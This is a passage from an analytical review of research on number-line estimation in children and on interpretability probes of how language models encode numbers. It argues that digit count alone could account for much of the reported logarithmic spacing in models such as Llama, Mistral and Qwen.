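Agreement across tasks is better evidence than a good fit on one task, because if λ came only from a strategy for the standard line, it probably wouldn't carry over to a line without an end or to dots. But the correlations pool kindergartners with adults, and λ falls with age, so age alone would produce some agreement. The correlations were also higher when the notation stayed the same, at 0.70 to 0.81 between numerals on the bounded line and numerals on the unbounded line, compared with 0.35 to 0.61 between numerals and dots. λ may therefore partly reflect the numerals rather than quantity in general.

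In the two unbounded tasks without information about 15, the mixed model described every participant best, but it was compared with only one other model. Cohen and colleagues also argue that in earlier experiments by Kim and Opfer, the edge of the computer screen acted as a right-hand end to the line. Participants who would have gone past the edge for a large number had to stop there, and cutting off the largest responses makes a plot look something like a log curve. They calculate that a person with a β of 1.4 and a unit of 32 pixels needs 2,271 pixels to draw a line for 21, which is wider than their 1,920-pixel monitor, so they used no number above 21. Link and colleagues noticed something similar on paper, where first-graders and adults tended to put the largest numbers near the end of the printed line, although that end had no label.

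### Dots that a child can place by area

If young children's curves came mainly from weak proportional reasoning, they should do badly whenever they map one scale onto another. Yuan, Prather and colleagues tested this in *Number Representations Drive Number-Line Estimates* with 90 children aged 4 to 6. All the children placed 18 numerals on a metre-long line from 1 to 1,000. Forty also placed cards with tightly clustered dots on a line from 1 dot to 1,000 dots, and the other fifty did the same with dots spread across the card. A cluster with more dots covers more of the card, so a child can match its size to a distance on the line without considering number. Spread-out dots fill a similar outline however many there are, which removes that shortcut, though the total inked area still grows with the number.

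| Material | R², log curve | R², straight line | λ | Children better described by log than by line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 0.97 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 87% |
| Clustered dots | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 37% |
| Spread-out dots | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 90% |

The children's average error was 21 percent of the line with clustered dots and 30 percent with each of the other materials. Children who could count to 100 placed numerals more accurately than those who could not, but they were not reliably more accurate with clusters. Yuan and colleagues conclude that 4- to 6-year-olds can scale proportions well enough, but that their limited knowledge of numbers holds them back. They also report that children's errors with numerals correlated more closely with their errors on spread-out dots (0.51) than on clusters (0.35), but with groups of 50 and 40 children, a gap of that size could easily be due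 to chance.

The experiment rules out the view that skill with proportions is all that limits young children. It is weaker evidence against Slusser and colleagues' version of the proportion-judgment account, because β in their formula already allows for a poor sense of the numbers themselves.

The clustered dots also show how a surface feature can produce a convincing number line. Most children's estimates for them were fairly linear because the size of the patch grows in proportion to the number of dots. A researcher who had only these estimates might conclude that the children represent numbers up to 1,000 linearly, but their estimates for numerals contradict this. A probe that relies on digit count would mislead a researcher in the same way.

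### Several models, one child at a time

*The Development of Symbolic and Non-Symbolic Number Line Estimations* (Sasanguie, Verschaffel and colleagues, 2016) fitted all three accounts to the same 110 Flemish children, who were in first, second and sixth grade. The children placed ten numerals and ten dot arrays on 0–100 lines, and the researchers used AICc to choose the best account for each child.

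For numerals, the proportion-judgment account fit best for 53 percent of first-graders and 75 percent of the children in each of the older grades. From the youngest grade to the oldest, the log-to-linear account fit best for 40, 21 and 10 percent, and the two-linear account for 7, 4 and 15 percent. For dots, the log-to-linear account led in first grade, with 41 percent against 31 for proportion judgment, but by sixth grade proportion judgment led with 62 percent. When the researchers retested the first- and second-graders on numerals a year later, the share best described by proportion judgment had risen from 59 to 67 percent in the younger group and from 69 to 82 percent in the older one.

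These percentages overstate how many children judged proportions, because the proportion account includes the plain power law, which does not use the right-hand end. The power law was the best proportion model for 47 percent of first-graders with numerals and 88 percent with dots.

The two-linear account also started at a disadvantage. For a model with K constants and n data points, AICc adds a penalty of

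2K + 2K(K + 1) / (n − K − 1).

With ten estimates per child, the penalty is 2.5 points for one constant, 10 for three and 16 for four. A model with two segments has three or four constants, so it has to fit the estimates far better than a power curve does to get the better score.

Sasanguie and colleagues compared a two-segment model only with a single straight line. The two-segment model fit better for 37 percent of first-graders when they estimated numerals and for 72 percent when they estimated dots. Dots have no digits, so place value cannot explain a bend in the estimates for dots. A bend at 10 is therefore better evidence of an effect of notation if it does not also appear with material that has no digits.

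In *Number Line Estimation Patterns and Their Relationship With Mathematical Performance*, Ruiz, Kohnen and Bull (2023) show how much the best-fitting model depends on which models are compared. They analysed the estimates of 276 Singaporean kindergartners for 26 numbers on a 0–100 line. When they compared only the log curve and the straight line, the line fit better for 64 percent of the children, which suggests that most had completed the shift. When they added the plain power law and the two cyclic models, the line fit best for only 16 percent. For 51.5 percent of the children, at least one other model was within two AICc points of the best, which is too close to choose between them.

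### Earlier trials and sequences without quantity

Cicchini, Anobile and Burr (2014), in *Compressive mapping of number to space reflects dynamic encoding mechanisms*, found that each estimate depends partly on the previous number, whereas the analyses so far treat estimates as independent. In both adults and schoolchildren, the previous number influenced the current response by up to 15 percent of its value. This influence draws responses toward the middle of the range, and Cicchini and colleagues argue that it is strong enough to produce the curved plot without a logarithmic scale.

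Kim and Opfer replied by examining the first trial, which no earlier trial could influence. Twenty adults placed dot arrays on a 0–30 line, and λ was 0.60 on the first trial and 0 on the last of 60. In a second experiment with 20 trials, λ fell from 0.70 to 0.18 among 80 adults. Among 70 children aged 5 and 6, it was 1 on both the first and the last trial. Compression therefore does not require earlier trials. In adults it faded as trials accumulated, although the influence of earlier numbers should have strengthened it.

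A later study, *Uncertainty and Prior Assumptions, Rather Than Innate Logarithmic Encoding*, confirmed with 78 adults that estimates of dot arrays are heavily compressed on the first trial. A log curve fit the responses well, but so did a Bayesian model with no fitted constants. In such a model, people who are unsure of a quantity shift their estimate toward the average they expect. They are less sure of large numbers, so they lower those estimates more than they raise small ones, and the curve flattens at the high end. This could happen even on the first trial, because the labelled ends already suggest what to expect. The first-trial test therefore rules out dependence on earlier trials as the sole cause but does not establish a logarithmic scale. These experiments also provide little evidence about numerals, since they used dots.

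Psychologists have also replaced the numbers with letters. Letters have an order but no magnitude, since D is not twice as much as B. If people space letters the way they space numbers, the spacing can't be specific to quantity. In *123s and ABCs*, Hurst, Leigh Monahan and colleagues (2014) argue that responses change from logarithmic to linear because people become fluent with the values of a sequence. Adults place letters along a line about as evenly as they place numbers. Even spacing may therefore show only that a person knows a sequence well.

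### Where the dispute stands

The dispute has narrowed since 2003 but is not settled. Good evidence suggests that older children and adults use reference points on a bounded line, because the M-shaped scatter appears there and not on the unbounded line. Knowledge of numbers also matters, particularly for young children. Aulet, Kaicher and Cantlon (2024), in *Converging neural evidence for number-specific mechanisms supporting number line estimation*, scanned young children's brains during the task. The intraparietal sulcus, a region that other studies link to number, was more active than in matched control tasks. This suggests that the task draws on number processing, but it does not show how the brain spaces the numbers.

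Psychologists have not settled whether young children's compressed plots reflect a compressed mental scale. A log curve, a plain power law, two straight segments and a pull toward the average can all produce such plots, and each new task has come with its own assumptions about how people turn a quantity into a response. The log-to-linear account has the best evidence of consistency across tasks, but that evidence does not show what causes the compression.

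### Counterparts in probing

These psychologists were not writing about language models, and the correspondence in the table below is an analogy, not an established protocol. The basis for the analogy is that researchers in both fields fit a formula to data about numbers and conclude from the fit that a representation exists.

| Practice | Reason from the number-line studies | Counterpart in probing |
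|---|---|---|
| Fit every serious rival, not only log against linear | The straight line's share fell from 64 to 16 percent when three more models competed | Test digit count, token count, leading digit and word frequency alongside value and log value |
| Change the readout | The M-shaped scatter disappears without a right-hand end | Compare the probe with the distances between hidden states and with the model's own answers |
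| Test whether bends lie at notation boundaries | Two segments beat a straight line even for dots | Look for jumps between 9 and 10, between 99 and 100, and wherever the token count changes |
| Run the task on material without magnitude | Adults space letters about as evenly as numbers | Probe letters, or digit strings such as phone numbers that identify something without measuring it |
| Check individuals before averaging | Half of the kindergartners fitted two or more models about equally well | Report each model, layer and prompt wording separately |
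| Seek agreement across tasks | λ correlates across eight tasks, most strongly within one notation | Fit the probe on one notation or kind of quantity and test it on another |

Averaging can create a curve that no individual has. Suppose one child's estimates bend at 12, another's at 20 and a third's at 40. Each child's plot consists of two straight segments, but the average has three small bends and looks much like a log curve. Averaging across a model's layers can mislead in the same way. If one layer separates numbers by digit count and a later one by value, similarity scores averaged over both may suggest a single, moderately compressed scale that neither layer contains.

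The notation test can be more precise for models than for children. All children who read ordinary numerals meet the same boundary at 10, so place value and familiarity are hard to separate there. Some models, such as Llama 3, give 9 and 10 a single token each, so a jump between them can't come from token count, though it may still come from digit count or from how often the two numerals occur in text.

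### Where the analogy fails

Psychologists have only the child's marks on the line, and must infer the child's sense of magnitude from them, although the marks also depend on the child's strategy, the line itself and the movement of the hand. Interpretability researchers can read a model's hidden state directly. They can also alter it and see whether the answer changes, whereas psychologists can't replace a child's sense of 43 with a sense of 70. Researchers can also easily eliminate dependence on earlier trials by presenting each number in its own prompt.

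Children in number-line studies aren't trained to produce a log curve, so the shape of their plots is a finding. With a probe, the researcher chooses which values it is trained to predict. A probe trained on log values will produce log-spaced predictions if it succeeds, and one trained on raw values will produce evenly spaced ones. Both can succeed on the same hidden states, so the shape of the predictions is weak evidence about how the model itself spaces numbers.

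A probe can also fit far more patterns than any formula in the children's debate. Suppose three numbers have the hidden states (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). These states are all equally far apart, so they contain no ordering. Yet a probe with weights (10, 20, 30) outputs exactly 10, 20 and 30, and one with weights (5, 900, 2) outputs exactly 5, 900 and 2. For the same reason, Cacioli's probe for 26 numbers could have fitted digit counts or random numbers just as perfectly, if no hidden state was a weighted sum of the others.

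Testing a probe on numbers left out of its training shows whether it has only fitted each training number separately. Suppose three training numbers each have a 1 in a different position, and a fourth, held-out number has its 1 in a position where the other three have 0. Ridge regression gives that position a weight of zero, so its prediction doesn't depend on the fourth number's size. Held-out numbers therefore matter more for probes than for children's curves, although they can't show whether a probe relies on digit count.

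The comparison between dots and numerals has no good equivalent in text. A child can see forty dots without reading a symbol, but the nearest substitute for a model that reads only text is a row of forty asterisks. Because a larger quantity always needs a longer row, replacing numerals with asterisks would link quantity and length more tightly than numerals do.

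## Could digit count alone produce the number lines reported in language models?

Two studies from 2025 report number lines that span many orders of magnitude. Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the logarithm of a number. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, in *Number Representations in LLMs*, looked for the direction along which the hidden states for numbers vary most. Both studies used numbers of many lengths, so hidden states that encoded only digit count would also have produced an ordered line. Calculations based on how each study chose its numbers show that this line would have matched several of the published scores, but not all of them.

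### A linear probe for the logarithm

Zhu and colleagues gave the two numbers in each addition question the same length and used every length from 2 to 10 digits equally often. They fitted three probes at every layer of Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. Two probes predicted the numbers in the question, each from the hidden state at that number's last digit, and the third predicted the model's own answer from the hidden state at the end of the question.

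R² was high at every layer. Mistral did better than the Llama 2 models, and the larger Llama 2 did no better than the smaller one. The predictions were most precise in the middle layers, but even there fewer than half came within one percent of the true number. An earlier version of the study, *Language Models Understand Numbers, at Least Partially* (2024), probed the hidden state at the end of the input and recovered the exact number less than 5 percent of the time. Two-digit numbers made up a ninth of the questions, so the probes must have missed more than half even of those.

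Zhu and colleagues also replaced the linear probes with small two-layer neural networks, which can fit curves as well as straight lines. The networks did no better, and the researchers concluded that models encode numbers' values linearly.

"Linearly" here refers to log₂ of the number, which was the target in every experiment. On that scale 10, 100 and 1000 are equally spaced, at 3.3, 6.6 and 10.0. A perfect probe would therefore place numbers at log-compressed positions along its direction, and that spacing would come from the researchers' choice of target. Later papers have nevertheless cited the study as evidence that the numbers themselves are evenly spaced. In the study of Weber's law, Cacioli says Zhu and colleagues found that linear targets fit better than logarithmic ones, but they never tried a raw-value target.

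The flat bands that Zhu and colleagues found in the first layer of Llama 2 take very little computation to produce. Both model families give each digit its own token, so digit count and token count are the same in this experiment. Every question also begins with the same words, so the position of the first number's last digit in the text gives the number's length.

### The score of a probe that reads only length

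Any whole number x with d digits equals m × 10^(d − 1) for some m between 1 and 10, so

log₁₀ x = (d − 1) + log₁₀ m.

For 4521, d is 4 and m is 4.521, so the logarithm, (d − 1) + log₁₀ m, is 3 + 0.655. Digit count gives a probe the first term exactly, but the probe has to estimate the second. If numbers are spread evenly within each length, as they are in Zhu and colleagues' questions, the average of log₁₀ m is 0.677, and using this average as the estimate minimises the squared error. The probe would then predict 10^3.677, or about 4,751, for every four-digit number.

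The error that remains is the variation in log₁₀ m, which has a variance of 0.065. The variance of d over nine equally common lengths is (9² − 1)/12 = 6.67. So the probe's R² is

6.67 / (6.67 + 0.065) = 0.990.

A probe that used only digit count would have a mean squared error of 0.065 on the log₁₀ scale. One log₁₀ unit equals 3.32 log₂ units, so the error on the log₂ scale would be 0.065 × 3.32², or about 0.72. The probe would seldom be within one percent of the true value. If it predicted 4,751 for every four-digit number, it would be that close only for numbers from 4,705 to 4,799, about 1 percent of the 9,000 four-digit numbers.

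A probe can therefore reach an R² of 0.99 without information about any individual digit. That score comes almost entirely from sampling equally many numbers of each of nine lengths. The next table gives the best R² that digit count alone can reach under other ways of sampling the numbers. For raw values, the probe predicts the average of all numbers with a given length.

| How the numbers are chosen | R² for log value | R² for raw value |
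|---|---|---|
| Lengths 2 to 10, equally common | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Uniform from 1 to a million | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| One length only | 0 | 0 |

When numbers are sampled uniformly up to a million, nine in ten have six digits, and digit count can't distinguish 100,000 from 999,999. Most of the variation in raw value lies within that range, so digit count has a low R² for raw value. Small numbers are rare in such a sample but lie far from the rest on a log scale, so identifying them by length explains much of the variation in log value, and the R² is still 0.65. If all the numbers have the same length, digit count is constant and its R² is zero on either scale.

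Hidden states that encoded only length could thus give an R² of 0.99, 0.65 or 0, depending on how the researcher chose the numbers. Published R² values from different samples therefore can't be compared without knowing what length alone would score on each sample. Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues, in *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously (Student Abstract)*, report that linear models reconstruct numbers from the embeddings of several major providers with an R² of at least 0.95. A probe that reads only length would beat that on a sample like Zhu and colleagues', but length would explain none of it if all the numbers had the same number of digits.

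### What the probes recover beyond length

High R² values are thus poor evidence that the probes in Zhu and colleagues' study detected more than length, but an appendix contains better evidence. For each question, the researchers drew a random number with the same digit count as the two numbers in the question, and trained a probe to predict it. The random number never appeared in the text, so the hidden states could reveal only its length. Probes for the real numbers had consistently lower errors. Zhu and colleagues included this test to check that the probes weren't powerful enough to find values the model does not encode. It also works as a baseline for digit count, although they do not describe it that way.

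The same appendix gives a second example. At positions before the second number appears, a probe for that number did about as well as a probe for the random one. Once the first number has appeared, the length of the second is predictable because the two always have the same number of digits, but none of the second number's digits are.

In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues used only eight-digit numbers and tested whether the hidden state at each digit encoded the value of the digits up to that point. In 12345678, for example, the state at the 3 should encode 123. All the partial numbers at a given position have the same length, so digit count explains none of the variation in their values. The researchers could read the partial value at every position, though the share of predictions within one percent fell as the partial number got longer.

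Neither test shows that the probes read a complete value. A number's first digit also strongly indicates its size. The table covers a hypothetical probe that has the first one or two digits as well as the digit count, again with each length from 2 to 10 equally common. The median relative error is the typical ratio between prediction and true value, minus one.

| What the probe reads | R² for log value | Mean squared error (log₂) | Within one percent | Median relative error |
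|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit count | 0.990 | 0.72 | about 1% | 58% |
| Digit count and first digit | 0.9998 | 0.017 | about 11% | about 5% |
| Digit count and first two digits | above 0.99999 | 0.0002 | over 80% | about 0.5% |

Fewer than half of the predictions from Zhu and colleagues' probes were within one percent of the true number, so the probes recovered less than a number's length and first two digits would provide. Yuchi and colleagues report more precise figures, which clearly show that their probe on Mistral 7B recovered more than the order of magnitude. Their numbers had 2 to 9 digits, with each length equally common, so length alone would give an R² of 0.988. The probe's R² was above 0.998 for decimals and scientific notation together, so it left at most a sixth as much variation unexplained as length alone would. Its median relative error was 2.3 percent, compared with 58 percent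 for length alone and about 5 percent for length plus the first digit.

Yuchi and colleagues' probe had an R² of only 0.51 and a median relative error of 19 percent on numbers taken from scientific papers. Predicting the synthetic numbers from digit count alone would give a far higher R², but a typical error three times as large. The two samples differ too much to compare either figure directly. Numbers in papers may cluster around a few common values, and a guess near such a cluster would often be close.

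The first digit could still explain the result after controlling for length. Among evenly spread numbers of the same length, the first digit alone gives an R² of 0.98 for log value and 0.99 for raw value. The eight-digit experiment therefore rules out digit count, but it can't distinguish a hidden state that records the leading digits separately from one that holds a rough estimate of the whole value, because the two would produce similar errors.

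The limited precision may also come from the probe. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, argue that earlier probes had the wrong form for the wave-like patterns in number embeddings. With a probe designed for these patterns, they decoded values from input embeddings almost perfectly. The wording of the questions also affects how well a probe works. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* reports that a standard probe decodes both numbers almost perfectly from bare additions, which differ only in their numbers, but fails to decode a digit from word problems it has not seen. Zhu and colleagues used bare additions in a fixed wording.

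### Changing the hidden states

Zhu and colleagues also changed hidden states to test whether the model uses the information the probes read. They used Mistral 7B and four-digit additions, which the model usually gets right. In one experiment, they replaced the hidden state at one digit with the state from a version of the question whose first number was 9999. Every number in these questions has four digits, so any effect on the answer must come from something other than length.

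For 5678 + 1234, the model's normal answer is 6912. When the researchers replaced the hidden state at the 5, the answer became 10,912, as if the first number were 9678. Replacing the state at the 8 gave 6913, as if the first number were 5679. Each replacement changed only one digit of the first number. But at each position, the probes had decoded the value of all the digits so far. If the model used that value, replacing the state at the last digit should have turned the number into something close to 9999. The result fits the separate digit codes proposed by Levy and Geva better than a single stored value.

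In the other experiment, Zhu and colleagues tried to raise the model's answer. They took the probe for the model's own answer, scaled its weight vector to length 1, and added twice that vector to the hidden state at the end of the question and at each new token. They counted an intervention as successful if the model gave a larger number than before. Intervening at layers 14 to 19 worked in 73 percent of cases, far more often than a control that only scaled up the hidden state. Intervening in early layers produced gibberish, and in late layers it left the answer unchanged. They conclude that the encoded values have a causal effect on the answer.

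The push affected the answer, but the experiment doesn't show that the direction represents value. The researchers had fitted their main probes to answers of many lengths, and length accounts for 99 percent of the variation in such a target. A direction that only made answers longer would therefore also have counted as a success. In the one successful example they print, 2936 + 3519, the answer changed from 6455 to 12,515 and gained a digit. A stricter test would have counted only answers that increased without gaining a digit.

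Zhu and colleagues also tried to set the answer to a specific value by shifting the hidden state just far enough for the probe to decode the new number. The model still gave its old answer. They suggest that the shift may have produced a hidden state unlike those the model normally produces. Until someone can set the answer this way, the evidence shows that the direction influences the size of the answer, but not that the position along it specifies a quantity.

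### A line found without labels

A probe's target determines its spacing, so AlQuabeh and colleagues used principal component analysis, which needs no target. They studied six models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B, Mistral 7B, and the older Pythia 2.8B and GPT-2 Large.

The researchers chose one group of numbers from 1 to 20 and other groups around powers of ten (81 to 120, 981 to 1,020, and so on). The prompt showed the model three examples of a number followed by an equals sign and the same number again, then a new number and an equals sign. They took the hidden state at this last equals sign and kept only the numbers that the model then repeated correctly. They analysed the layer in which the first component accounted for the largest share of the variation.

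Two measures describe the resulting line. A rank correlation shows how well positions on the line follow the order of the numbers, with 1 for a perfect order. A scaling value describes the spacing. To calculate it, the researchers average the positions within each group, measure the steps from one group to the next, and find the factor by which the steps grow. If the line spaced numbers evenly by value, each step would be ten times as long as the one before, giving a scaling value of 10. Equal steps give a value of 1, which indicates logarithmic spacing. A value below 1 means the line compresses large numbers even more than a logarithm does.

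The rank correlation was between 0.93 and 0.97 for five of the six models and 0.41 for Llama 3.1. The scaling values ranged from 0.54 for Pythia to 1.33 for Llama 3.2. AlQuabeh and colleagues describe the higher values as approaching linear spacing, but all the values are far closer to 1 than to 10. They conclude that the way models compress numbers resembles the logarithmic number line psychologists have proposed for people.

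A number line based only on digit count would also look logarithmic on these measures. The group from 81 to 120 contains 19 numbers with two digits and 21 with three, so its average digit count is 2.53. The average is 3.53 for the group around 1,000 and 4.53 for the group around 10,000. The steps between these averages are equal, and the scaling value is 1. With five groups of equal size, digit count alone would also have a rank correlation of about 0.98 with the numbers' order, higher than any of the published values.

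Each group of numbers spans a power of ten, so the groups would have allowed a much better test of whether the first component follows log value or digit count. The numbers 999 and 1000, for example, have almost the same log value but different digit counts. Each group would form a single cluster if the component followed log value, but would split in two at the power of ten if it followed digit count. AlQuabeh and colleagues calculated the scaling value from group averages, which hide this difference. Cacioli has since found that hidden states change abruptly where numbers gain a digit, even in Llama 3, where the extra digit doesn't change the token count. In the Weber's-law study, however, digit count explains far less of the distances between hidden states than log value does.

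### Random letters in place of numbers

Longer numbers often take more tokens, and AlQuabeh and colleagues controlled for this. They replaced the numbers with random letter strings whose lengths matched the tokenised numbers, and used the same kind of prompt. Random letters have no magnitude, so any order among them must come from the strings themselves.

They also analysed both the numbers and the letter strings with partial least squares. Like a probe, this supervised method takes a target value for each item and finds a direction that varies with it. For numbers, the target was the number itself. Letters have no numerical value, so the researchers assigned each letter a random but fixed one and read the string as a number in base 26. The table gives the results of both methods, each for the layer where it accounted for the most variation.

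| Model | Rank correlation, unsupervised: numbers / letters | Scaling value, unsupervised: numbers / letters | Rank correlation, supervised: numbers / letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 / 0.45 | 0.83 / 1.21 | 0.93 / 0.88 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.94 / 0.89 | 0.54 / 0.53 | 0.78 / 0.90 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 / 0.11 | 0.58 / 0.80 | 0.96 / 0.81 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 / 0.89 | 1.05 / 0.60 | 0.88 / 0.86 |
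| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 / 0.56 | 1.14 / 0.16 | 0.93 / 0.93 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.93 / 0.57 | 1.33 / 0.47 | 0.91 / 0.93 |

With the supervised method, letter strings had rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.93. They were ordered more accurately than the numbers in Pythia and Llama 3.2, and equally well in Llama 3.1. This is largely because the target was each string's value in base 26, where a string with one more letter is nearly always larger, just as a number with one more digit is always larger in base 10. A direction that tracks only string length would therefore put the letters in nearly the right order. The control shows that a supervised projection can find a convincing line in strings that don't represent quantities, so rank correlations of about 0.9 for numbers are no evidence of magnitude when letters reach the same level.

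The unsupervised results are more favourable to numbers. Letters had a much lower rank correlation than numbers in Llama 2, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, but in Pythia and Mistral they reached 0.89. Pythia's letter and number lines also have almost the same scaling value, so they are hard to tell apart. Five of the six letter lines have a scaling value below 1, which would count as compression if the items were numbers. Some of these values mean little, because spacing is hard to interpret when the items are out of order, as GPT-2's letters are.

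AlQuabeh and colleagues base their case for magnitude on a different comparison, between numbers and random letter strings. The first component accounted for 31 to 60 percent of the variation among hidden states for numbers, but only 16 to 24 percent for letters. They infer that numbers naturally fall along a line and random letters don't. However, the numbers just below 100,000 in their groups all begin with 999, and those just above it all begin with 1000, while random letter strings of the same length share no such prefix. The hidden states for letters therefore vary more within a given length, so length itself accounts for a smaller share of the variation. A fair control would use letter strings with the same repetition as the numbers, for example a group in which all the strings begin with the same three letters.

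The comparison between the two methods also shows that the target strongly affects spacing. With the supervised method, the scaling values for numbers rose to between 1.15 and 14.87, although the models and numbers were the same. This method used the raw value as its target, which would give a scaling value of 10, and the projections moved towards that spacing. AlQuabeh and colleagues make this point and trust the unsupervised result for that reason. The same point applies to Zhu and colleagues' probes, whose log₂ target shifts the spacing in the opposite direction.

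They also point to Zhu and colleagues' experiment with eight-digit numbers as a sign of logarithmic encoding, because the probe's accuracy fell for longer partial numbers. But that accuracy is the share of predictions within one percent of the true value, so it measures relative error. If a hidden state encoded the logarithm with the same amount of noise everywhere, the typical percentage error would be the same for large and small numbers. The fall in accuracy means that longer numbers are harder to read from the hidden state, which logarithmic spacing alone doesn't predict.

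In a final experiment, the researchers used facts instead of written numbers. They asked two Llama models for the birth years of celebrities and the populations of cities and countries, kept the correct answers, and applied the supervised method to the hidden state at the question mark. For birth years, the rank correlation was 0.84 in Llama 3.1 but only 0.03 in the much smaller Llama 3.2. Digit count is unlikely to explain the 0.84, because nearly all celebrities have four-digit birth years and the question doesn't contain the year. Populations vary widely in digit count, which could help to order them, yet the correlations were only 0.63 and 0.62.

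### Numbers from 1 to 9

The simplest way to remove differences in digit count is to use only one-digit numbers. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, studied the numbers 1 to 9 as digits and as English words. They placed the numbers in sentences for tasks such as stating a quantity ("I have a total of 3 apples"), comparing two numbers, adding, multiplying, and naming the next number, an odd number or a prime number. They tested two older models, BERT and GPT-2, and the general and mathematical versions of Qwen2.5-7B. For most of the analyses, they used the hidden state at the number, three quarters of the way through the layers.

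The study found that the hidden states for two numbers were less similar the further apart the numbers were, and that the similarity also depended on the ratio between the numbers. Both patterns held across most tasks in BERT and in the mathematical Qwen model. People show similar effects when they compare numbers. Length can't produce these patterns among the digits 1 to 9, because each is one character long. It could contribute a little for the number words, since the number of letters in "one" to "nine" correlates at 0.47 with value.

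Hu and colleagues then asked whether the nine numbers keep the same arrangement from task to task. They used Procrustes analysis, which moves, rotates and resizes one set of points to fit another as closely as possible, and measures the remaining mismatch. The average mismatch between tasks was about 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when they shuffled the numbers' identities. The arrangement is very stable, even though the hidden states for different tasks vary mostly along different directions. The main directions for one task usually accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in another.

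A stable arrangement is weaker evidence of magnitude than it may seem. In every task, the hidden state at each of the nine digits starts from that digit's fixed embedding, and the layers add to it. Nine letters or surnames might also keep their relative positions across sentences and so pass the same shuffling test, which shows only that the points keep their identities. The number words provide a partial check, since "three" and 3 are different tokens. In the plots, words and digits occupy separate regions but run in the same order, and that order, rather than the stability, suggests something about number.

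Hu and colleagues also report that in the mathematical Qwen model, the direction that separates odd from even numbers is almost perpendicular to the magnitude direction, at 88.8 degrees. They interpret this as the model encoding magnitude and parity separately. For prime and composite numbers, the angle is 68.8 degrees. The choice of numbers favours these results. From 1 to 9, the odd and even numbers both average 5, so parity is unrelated to magnitude. The primes average 4.25 and the composites 6.75, so a direction that separates them will tend to partly align with magnitude, as Hu and colleagues partly acknowledge.

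With only nine numbers, order and quantity are also hard to separate. The digits 1 to 9 often appear in order in text, and a model could place 3 between 2 and 4 for that reason alone. The ratio effect is some evidence of more than order, because rank alone would put 8 and 9 as far apart as 1 and 2. However, small numbers are much more common in text than large ones, and a hidden state that varied with a numeral's frequency could produce a similar effect.

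## Does compressed spacing remain once digit count is accounted for?

A number line that tracked only digit count would look logarithmic, so evidence for compressed spacing has to go beyond what digit count predicts. Jon-Paul Cacioli examined this in two preregistered studies from 2026. One, on Weber's law, compares logarithmic with even spacing for numbers from 1 to 1000. The other tests for extra distance between hidden states where numbers gain a digit. Cacioli concludes that the spacing is logarithmic and that digit count adds a smaller effect of its own, but his data support only part of that conclusion.

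### Why a model might compress large numbers

According to Weber's law, the smallest difference a person can notice grows in proportion to the quantity. Someone who can barely tell 10 from 12 can barely tell 100 from 120. A log-compressed scale with the same uncertainty everywhere produces this result, because 10 and 12 are as far apart on it as 100 and 120.

Cacioli explains such a scale by efficient coding, a theory from neuroscience. A system with limited capacity does best if it reserves most of its precision for the quantities it meets most often. In the version that *Efficient sampling and noisy decisions* describes, the smallest noticeable difference at a value is inversely proportional to how often that value occurs. Suppose the number x occurs with a frequency proportional to x^(−α). The scale should then stretch in proportion to x^(−α) at each point, and adding up the stretches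 from 1 to x gives the position

s(x) = (x^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − α),

which becomes ln x when α is 1.

In his sample of web pages, Cacioli estimated α at 0.77, which gives an exponent of 0.23 and milder compression than a logarithm. The distance from 100 to 1000 would be 1.7 times the distance from 10 to 100, whereas on a log scale the two are equal. Cacioli considers any α between 0.5 and 1.5 close enough to logarithmic. But the exponent he fitted to the hidden states was about 0.01 in every model, which is practically a logarithm. He suggests that models compress more strongly than brains because they lack biological limits, or because numbers share the space of hidden states with everything else. The repeated 0.01 may also just be the smallest value the fitting procedure allowed.

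Comparing models trained on different texts is another way to test efficient coding. Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues, in *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, counted the integers up to 10,000 in four training corpora and measured the number lines of nine models trained on them. The number line was less compressed in models trained on corpora where large numbers were more common. This fits the theory, but the nine models share only four corpora, so there are few independent comparisons, and the corpora may differ in other ways that matter.

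### Logarithmic against even spacing

The Weber's-law study used 26 numbers: 1 to 10, 15, the tens from 20 to 90, and 100, 150, 200, 300, 500, 700 and 1000. Cacioli put each into five short sentences and averaged its hidden states across them. At each layer he measured the distances between all 325 pairs and fitted two equations,

distance = a + b · |x₁ − x₂|  and  distance = a + b · |ln x₁ − ln x₂|.

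In the two main models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, the log equation fit better than even spacing at all 16 layers in the second half of the network, with both distance measures. At Llama's best layers, the log equation's R² was 0.83 to 0.88, against 0.14 to 0.32 for even spacing. The version of Llama without instruction training gave nearly the same result, so the spacing arises when the model learns to predict text. The log equation also fit better in Qwen2.5-7B, but its R² was at most 0.54 in the middle layers.

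Cacioli presents this as settling a conflict between the logarithmic spacing that AlQuabeh and colleagues found and the linear spacing he attributes to Zhu and colleagues, who never tested for it. His reference list also gives the wrong co-authors for AlQuabeh's paper.

The more serious difficulty is that digit count and log value nearly coincide in this set of numbers. Across the 26 numbers, the squared deviations of log₁₀ x from its mean add up to 16.59. If each number is compared with the mean for its own length instead, the deviations add up to 0.78 for the one-digit numbers, 0.96 for the two-digit numbers and 0.51 for the three-digit numbers. The number 1000 is alone in its group and adds nothing. Digit count therefore accounts for

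1 − (0.78 + 0.96 + 0.51) / 16.59 = 0.86,

or 86 percent of the variation in log value.

The overlap is smaller for distances, which are what the study analysed. Across the 325 pairs, the difference in digit count accounts for 64 percent of the variation in log distance and 36 percent of the variation in plain numerical distance. Hidden states spaced purely by digit count would therefore also fit the log equation better than the linear one, with an R² of 0.64 against 0.36. Spacing the digit counts unevenly could raise the log R² to at most 0.67. Llama's R² of 0.83 to 0.88 is well above that limit, so its hidden states must also separate numbers of the same length, roughly by size. Qwen's R² of 0.54 is below the limit, so it does not show whether Qwen's hidden states do the same.

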